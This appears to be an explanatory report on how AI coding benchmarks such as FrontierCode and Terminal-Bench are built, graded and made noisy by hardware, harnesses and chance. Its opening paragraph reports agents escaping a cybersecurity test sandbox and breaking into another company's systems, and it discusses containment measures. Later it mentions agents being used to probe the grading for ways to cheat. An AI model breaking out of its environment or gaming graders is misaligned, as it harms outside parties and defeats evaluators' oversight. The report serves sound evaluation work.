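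A sandbox with live services and an open network would be the most realistic and the most dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into another company's systems, so evaluators need to contain open sandboxes firmly. For the expenses app, that means a simulated payment service, no production passwords, and a proxy outside the agent's control that limits both what the agent can send and what it can read.

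## FrontierCode: tasks and grading written by maintainers

METR needed people to read every change, so repeating its study for each new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to collect maintainers' judgement in advance with FrontierCode, a benchmark it released on June 8, 2026. Maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and programs and language models apply those criteria to each new solution.

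### Short prompts from 36 projects

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers chose the tasks by hand and spent over 40 hours on each. Some tasks come from chains of several pull requests and some from freeform requests, whereas each SWE-bench task comes from a single pull request.

Each prompt consists of a task description and the project's own guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The description is about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the guidelines are like those that many projects already keep in a file for coding agents. The agent has to work out everything else from the code, as a new contributor would.

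Cognition keeps the tasks private, but the projects are public. In 60% of the original tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). In the other 40%, an agent with web access could find the whole reference solution online. Version 1.1 therefore gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. It still allows ordinary web research.

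Cognition reports results on three nested sets, called Extended (all 150 tasks), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three at launch, scoring 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. The table splits the tasks into thirds, which makes the results clearer. Its last two rows are estimates calculated from the three published scores.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
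|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose writers took part in the project, took the low Diamond score as a sign that coding is much less "solved" than popular benchmarks imply. That is true of the hardest tasks, but on the easiest third, both models usually met the maintainers' requirements. Cognition does not explain how it ranked the tasks by difficulty. If it used models' results, the Diamond scores are low partly because it chose tasks that those models had failed.

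### One failed blocker gives zero

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. Non-blockers cover things like readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Suppose the task is to restore the missing cent in the expenses library, and the maintainer writes five criteria.

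| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up and differ by at most one cent | Yes | 4 | Met | Met |
| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Met |
| Only `bills.py` and its test file change | Yes | 1 | Met | Failed |
| The agent's new test detects the old bug | No | 1 | Met | Met |
| The code uses the library's existing functions | No | 2 | Failed | Met |

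Solution A scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. Solution B meets criteria worth 9 out of 10 but scores zero because the agent also tidied an unrelated file. If an agent wrote A in three of its five attempts and B in the other two, its pass rate would be 60% and its average score 48%.

In practice, score and pass rate are much closer. For the Main set, Agentpedia lists a score of 46.3% and a pass rate of 48.8% for Claude Fable 5, 34.3% and 37.3% for Opus 4.8, and 25.5% and 28.2% for GPT-5.5. Dividing score by pass rate shows that passing solutions earned 90% to 95% of the available weight. The non-blockers therefore make very little difference to a model's score, which depends almost entirely on which criteria the maintainers chose as blockers.

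Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and reports the average score from the best setting. This slightly favours models with many settings, since the highest of several averages is partly due to luck.

### The graders

Ordinary hidden tests check whether the change works. Shell commands check that the project still builds and that the code follows its formatting rules.

The harness also runs the agent's own tests on the old, unfixed code, where they must fail. In the expenses library, a test that splits 90 cents among three people would pass on the old code, so it wouldn't detect the missing cent. A test that splits 100 cents would fail. This check is weaker when the task adds a new function. Any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test checks nothing else.

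Limits on scope catch changes like the one in solution B. A maintainer can list the files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and can cap the number of changed lines or files. A language model can check finer limits, such as whether the change stays inside one function.

For open-ended tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, for example, if an agent called its new function `read_type_hint`, mutagent could replace `get_annotation` in the test file with that name. The tests would then run as usual, so the model would not decide the result.

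The model could also wrongly weaken the test or, because mutagent can edit the application code too, repair the solution. Aggarwal and Hu's study suggests that a model can loosen fair tests too far. Mutagent should make fewer such errors because changing names and wording is a much narrower task, but Lu and colleagues give no separate error rate for mutagent.

Another language model judges code quality. It reads the change and a written instruction from the maintainer, such as to check that the code follows a particular design, and gives a score that must reach a threshold. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests where those are enough. They don't report how often the model agrees with the maintainer who wrote the instruction, which matters a good deal because its verdict can reduce a score to zero.

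### Deliberate wrong solutions and valid alternatives

Before Cognition accepts a task, its author tries to break the grading in two ways. First, the author tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Then the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid.

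Two sample solutions would have exposed the flaws in the expenses library's tests. A wrong solution that charges all the spare cents to one person would have passed the test that tries only one bill, and a valid answer of 33, 33, 34 would have failed a test that accepts only 34, 33, 33.

The author also writes four solutions of varying quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to make sure the criteria separate better code from worse. An experienced team leader then reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Most tasks go back for revision several times.

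This is more thorough than OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench, in which developers only rated the tests. But an author who knows the criteria may struggle to imagine how someone else would read the prompt. Dan and colleagues tested every rewritten SWE-Bench Pro instruction on an engineer new to the task, while Cognition's researchers solved only a random subset of the FrontierCode tasks themselves.

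Cognition hasn't published a human score either, so FrontierCode has no baseline comparable to METR's 68%. If experienced contributors who saw only the prompt passed 60% of the Main tasks, Opus 4.8's 37.3% pass rate would look much better than it does against an assumed 100%.

### Quality or one maintainer's taste

One task comes from a C++ tool for JSON schemas, which describe the structure of data. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` to each warning and prints it to standard error, the output channel for error messages. It must then use this function for every warning in the codebase.

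Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n"
              << "Few programs need this.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n";
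std::cerr << "Few programs need this.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, but the second fails a blocker and scores zero. Lu and colleagues object that it assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. If the maintainer later sent warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen.

That is a real design fault, and an agent could have foreseen it. The prompt's instructions are to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the function, and the second line is part of a warning. In the pylint task, by contrast, good judgement would not have led an agent to choose the name `get_annotation`. The agent does have one excuse here, because the prompt also specifies using the function for messages of the form `warning: <message>`, and the continuation lines lack that prefix.

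Whether the fault deserves a zero is more a matter of taste. A maintainer might well hold up a pull request over it, but would probably leave a comment, and the agent could fix the code in a minute. FrontierCode gives the agent no second attempt, and a solution with this fault gets the same score as one that doesn't compile.

Taste matters to merging, since a contributor has to satisfy the project's maintainer. One maintainer's unusual preference also has less effect on an average over 36 projects. But preferences that many maintainers share, or that Cognition's reviewers encouraged, would not average out. Cognition could measure this by showing pairs of solutions like these to other maintainers and asking whether they would block the second one. If most would, the criterion measures quality, but an even split would mean that a zero mostly reflects who wrote the task.

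### Two meanings of 81%

Lu and colleagues describe their main evidence of accuracy in two different ways. At the top of the announcement, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Further down, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", which also covers correct solutions that the grading rejects.

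The difference could be large. Suppose SWE-bench Pro misjudges 20 of every 100 solutions, accepting ten wrong ones and rejecting ten correct ones. If FrontierCode accepts 81% fewer wrong solutions but rejects just as many correct ones, it misjudges about 12. If it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds, it misjudges about 4. Strict blockers should reduce false positives but could easily increase false negatives, so a figure that covers only false positives would leave out the error FrontierCode is more likely to make.

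The comparison also uses the version of SWE-bench Pro from before Dan and colleagues repaired it, and Cognition judged the accuracy of its own benchmark. An outsider can often settle whether a solution's behaviour is wrong by running it, but judgments about design depend on the standard the maintainer chose, and nobody else can check them because the tasks are private. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

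### Three versions in five months

On June 8, Lu and colleagues described Diamond as unsaturated, with a top score of 13.4%. The next day, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that it scored highest on FrontierCode even at medium effort. It scored 29.3% on Diamond, according to Digital Applied (2026). The table shows the best score in each published comparison. Scores from different versions don't form a single trend.

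| Version | Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Main | June 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 Main | June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% |
| 1.1 Main | September 10 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| 1.1 Main | October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

The September score comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), and both October scores come from Cognition's announcement of version 2.0. Version 1.1 kept the set sizes of 1.0, but its rule on internet use could lower a model's score. Cognition also runs models in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin.

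Version 2.0 changed much more. It draws on 55% more projects and adds security patches and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines. Tasks also have 43% more blockers.

Some of the new blockers test what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both. This is close to the fault OpenAI found in sympy-18199, where the hidden tests covered two problems that the description didn't mention. Cognition argues that an agent can infer the requirements from the prompt and the code. That seems fair for a duplicated bug. Less obvious omissions are harder to judge, and adding more criteria of this kind is likely to increase the number of tasks with disputed criteria.

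More blockers lower scores even if the work gets no harder. If a task has seven blockers and an agent meets each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it passes the task 56% of the time (0.92⁷). With 43% more blockers, or ten, it passes 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The added blockers alone could account for Opus 5.5's fall from 54.6% to 45.5%. Weaker models lost more than the same calculation predicts, probably because the larger tasks were too hard for them.

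| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, made by training Kimi K3 further. In September Cognition advertised it as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 while costing 64% less. On version 2.0 it fell from third place to sixth, a result Cognition published even though it made its model look worse. The fall doesn't show that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, because Kimi K3 lost about as many points. SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the extra training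 helped about equally on both. That training could still favour both versions, since Cognition designed them.

### How long the tasks lasted

Version 2.0 replaced the first generation of tasks after 20 weeks. Leaked answers probably had little to do with the replacement, since Fable 5's jump came one day after the announcement, too soon for a model to have trained on anything in it. Keeping tasks private slows contamination, but a benchmark can still become outdated quickly as models improve.

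The top score on version 1.1 was 54.6%, so the benchmark wasn't saturated. It was closer to what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnant, with the leading models scoring close together and well below the maximum. The eight models in the table spanned only 10.7 points. If the tasks vary in difficulty like the 40 in the previous section (V = 0.14 and W = 0.10), the standard error for 100 tasks and five attempts is 4.0 points. Two models' totals would then have to differ by about 11 points to show a significant difference on their own. On version 2.0 the same models span 27.8 points, so the harder tasks restored much of the benchmark's ability to distinguish them.

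The original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, or about three years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed for SWE-Bench Pro V2, that would cost $600,000, compared with about $40,000 for V2's engineer review. The $600,000 excludes the time of Cognition's own reviewers, and maintainers of well-known projects may charge more. To replace 150 such tasks every 20 weeks, Cognition would need seven or eight people writing full-time, although it can reuse some tasks and keep the old ones for testing weaker models.

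Writing the criteria in advance is probably more efficient than reviewing every solution by hand, provided that the graders apply them as the maintainers would. Testing one model at one effort setting produces 750 solutions, five for each task. If a maintainer spent half an hour on each, 6,000 hours would cover only 16 combinations of model and setting, and Cognition's leaderboard compares many models at several settings each.

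## Terminal-Bench: how hardware, software and chance move a score

Unlike FrontierCode, which only Cognition can run, Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of command-line tasks that anyone can run. Two teams that test the same model on the same tasks often get different results. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% when the Terminal-Bench team ran it and 82.7% in Anthropic's table, which R&D World (2026) reproduces. That 3.8-point difference is larger than many of the leads that companies announce.

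### Four versions in under a year

A terminal is a text window for typing commands to a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution. The agent might have to compile a program, train a model or configure a server.

An agent can sometimes fix a SWE-bench bug by reading the code and editing a line, but most terminal tasks also require large programs to finish running. If the container runs out of memory during a long compilation, the agent fails even if all its commands were correct. A slow processor can have the same effect when there is a time limit, so the score depends partly on the hardware.

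In November 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) announced version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, and Harbor, a program that runs the tasks in containers. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of those tasks. Some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, some had instructions that did not match the tests, and some gave valid solutions too little time or memory to finish. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks. Version 4.0, in use by the end of August 2026, has 66 tasks, none of them new according to Snorkel AI.

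The table combines results from the Terminal-Bench team, Cognition, the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and the software company Vellum, which repeats OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 43.5% | 52.3% |
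| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | – | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | – | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | – | 27.3% |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 was saturated by September 10, 2026, when Cognition published its comparison. Six leading models scored within 4.5 points of one another on version 2.1, but their scores were spread over almost 38 points on version 4.0. Cognition's own SWE-2 ranked first of the six on version 2.1 and fourth on version 4.0, where it scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra.

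Terminal-Bench numbers its versions by a rule that other benchmarks could copy. The first number changes when evaluators must run the agents again, for instance because a task or a memory limit has changed. The second changes when they only need to regrade saved results, and the third when the old scores are still valid. Version 4.0 has no new tasks, but its new limits and repaired instructions make scores from version 3.0 out of date.

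### How much memory is worth six points

Anthropic noticed the effect of hardware when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to how the cluster enforced memory limits.

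Container software has two memory settings: the amount it reserves for a container in advance, and the limit at which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount in each task's specification. Suppose a task specifies 4 GB and the agent's compiler briefly needs 4.2 GB. The software immediately stops the container, and the attempt fails. If the guarantee stays at 4 GB but the limit is 12 GB, the compiler can finish. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed such temporary peaks.

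Anthropic then ran the same tasks under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and harness each time. The strictest setting enforced the specification exactly (1x), and the most generous had no limit.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Gain in score over 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score rose by only about 2, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. A gain that size could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, about two points of that gain must have come from attempts that previously ran to the end and failed, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that did not work before.

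In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics with only Python's standard library and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which models do better, as well as how high they score.

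Anthropic concludes that extra memory up to 3x makes the test more stable without making it easier. That is a reasonable working rule, but a p-value of 0.40 doesn't rule out a gain. A real gain of two points would fit the data just as well, and many leaderboard leads are no bigger than that. The six-point gain over the whole range is much better supported (p < 0.01).

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic gave the agent up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points.

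The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with far more memory and time than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. This removes one source of error, but an agent that takes seven hours now gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes.

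Scores rose between versions 3.0 and 4.0, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.6 points on version 3.0 and trails it by 4.7 on version 4.0. Removing eight tasks explains little of this. Two of the eight were so easy that all the latest models solved them every time. Even if Fable 5 never solved the other six, dropping all eight would have raised its score only from 33.8% to about 34.9%, but it scored 42.0%. The other seven points must come from the 19 repaired tasks, the new limits, chance or a difference in the models' settings. Fable 5 uses about twice as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have lost more attempts to the old time limits.

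### Ten runs of the same agent

Scores also vary when nothing about the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, with ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified for each combination, or 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

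Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. Runs differed even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token and every run should be identical. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

One different word can change the outcome. In two attempts at a Django task, the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it went straight to a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

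Results in *SWE-agent* (2024) imply that such variation is larger than the paper suggested. It reported six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with scores from 17.3% to 18.7%, and called the variance relatively low. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once in two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)², which exceeds p by p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. GPT-4 solved 17.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 23.9% in two, so the variance averaged about 0.06 per task. On 300 tasks, that gives a standard deviation of sqrt(0.06/300), or 1.4 points, nearly three times the reported 0.49, so the six scores probably agreed so closely by luck.

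To find out whether one agent is better than another on a fixed set of tasks, an evaluator therefore needs several runs of each. With a standard deviation of σ between runs and a true difference of δ, the number of runs per agent is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 is for the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs and a one-point difference takes 36, matching the numbers Bjarnason and colleagues report. Their strongest agent scored only about 64%. A model that solves 95% of the tasks has fewer that it might either pass or fail, so its score probably varies less between runs.

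If Claude's attempts vary as much as those of the models in this study, the same calculation gives Anthropic's 1.54-point rise on SWE-bench a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain it. But the score went up with each increase in memory, which is some evidence of a real effect.

### One model in several harnesses

The choice of harness changes some models' scores much more than others'. It made differences of up to 11% and 15% on SWE-bench Verified, as noted in the first section, and Epoch AI found that it affects weaker models most. When Dan and colleagues compared harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

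Of the three harnesses, mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool for typing commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. These differences alone don't explain the results, because Inkling did best in OpenCode and worst in Pi. It solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a split far too uneven to be chance.

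For Kimi K3 the corresponding numbers were 17 and 6 (p = 0.03), the only significant result among six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Even if the harness made no difference, six comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one such result, so the evidence for an effect on these two models is weak.

A harness can also cause an agent to fail by accident. Pi and OpenCode supplied their own copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, which differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's copy, and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these attempts as failures. They had already repaired some containers in which Pi or OpenCode would not install.

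The largest recent difference between harnesses comes from a test outside coding, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that used an adapter for OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for finding out what a model can do at its best. The version 3.0 leaderboard takes the second approach, running Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, so each score reflects both the model and its harness. The hosting service and programming interface also affect scores. Epoch AI found that some hosts of open-weight models cut answers short, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface.

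### Whether a three-point lead survives

Suppose model A scores 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and model B scores 55%, with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. A passed ten more of its 330 attempts than B did.

The effect of chance is the easiest to calculate. The variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies an average variance of about 0.11 per attempt, close to the 0.10 assumed for the 40-task test in the section on CursorBench. With a variance of 0.10 and 330 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is sqrt(2 × 0.10/330), or 2.5 points. Two equally good models would therefore show a gap of at least three points about 22% of the time. With 13 attempts per task, a three-point lead would just reach statistical significance.

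Running more attempts doesn't help if the two tests differed in some other way. The table uses the results above to show how far each difference might move the lead.

| Source of variation | Possible effect on the lead | Do more attempts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, one attempt per task | Standard error of 5.5 points | Yes |
| Chance, five attempts per task | Standard error of 2.5 points | Yes |
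| Memory limit of 1x for one model, 3x for the other | About 2 points | No |
| Memory limit of 1x for one model, none for the other | About 6 points | No |
| Different harnesses | 1 to 8 points | No |

If A's developer set no memory limit and B's enforced the specification exactly, subtracting the six points found in Anthropic's experiment from A's score would turn its three-point lead into a three-point deficit. Version 4.0's calibrated limits should reduce this effect, but only for evaluators who use them. If A also ran in a harness that suited it and B ran in one that did not suit it, the only way to find the true difference would be to run both models again under the same conditions.

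Suppose an independent evaluator does this, with 20 attempts per task, and A still leads by three points. The standard error is now 1.2 points, so the lead is large enough to conclude that A is better than B at these 66 tasks in that harness. With so few tasks, we still can't be sure that A is better at terminal work in general.

Published scores also vary with who runs the test. Claude Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points in the Terminal-Bench team's runs of version 2.1, but by only 1.6 in Anthropic's figures. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 research tasks, Fable 5 scores 21.4% on the official leaderboard, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4%. In Anthropic's table, as Vellum reports it, Fable 5 scores 24.7% and moves ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which stays at 22.4%. Anthropic puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so neither order is good evidence of which model is better.

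Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented their setups and the setups match. That threshold is too low for a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where even a ten-point lead could be due to chance if models get one attempt per task.

### What evaluators need to publish

Two scores are comparable if the evaluators used the same tasks, limits and harness, and made enough attempts. A usable report might read: "Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, all 66 tasks, five attempts each; Codex 0.155.1 at high effort; guaranteed memory as specified, container stopped at three times that; eight-hour limit; open web; run on four days in October." Anthropic recommends stating both memory settings for each task. It also recommends spreading the runs over several days, because it has seen scores fluctuate with the time of day. It suspects this happens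 because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but has not measured the effect.

Evaluators should also say what they did with attempts that crashed. If one team counts them as failures and another repeats them, the second will score higher. In their harness study, Dan and colleagues repeated an attempt once if it timed out or the infrastructure stopped it without a passing grade. They applied this rule to all nine combinations and released the grades and exact settings, so others can check whether the rule made a difference.

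All this is harder in a realistic sandbox. An evaluator can copy a SWE-bench container exactly and close its network. But since version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, some tasks have used several connected containers or graphics processors, and agents have had access to the open web. Nobody can restore the web to its state on the day of another evaluator's test, because pages change, packages are updated, and solutions appear online. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

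Realistic tasks also tend to be longer, so an early difference between runs has more time to grow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation between runs on tasks that involve several applications. On one task, the same model's score ranged from zero to 0.679, although every run began from an identical copy of the software. Evaluators therefore need more attempts at the tasks that cost the most to run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one leaderboard run of Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens.
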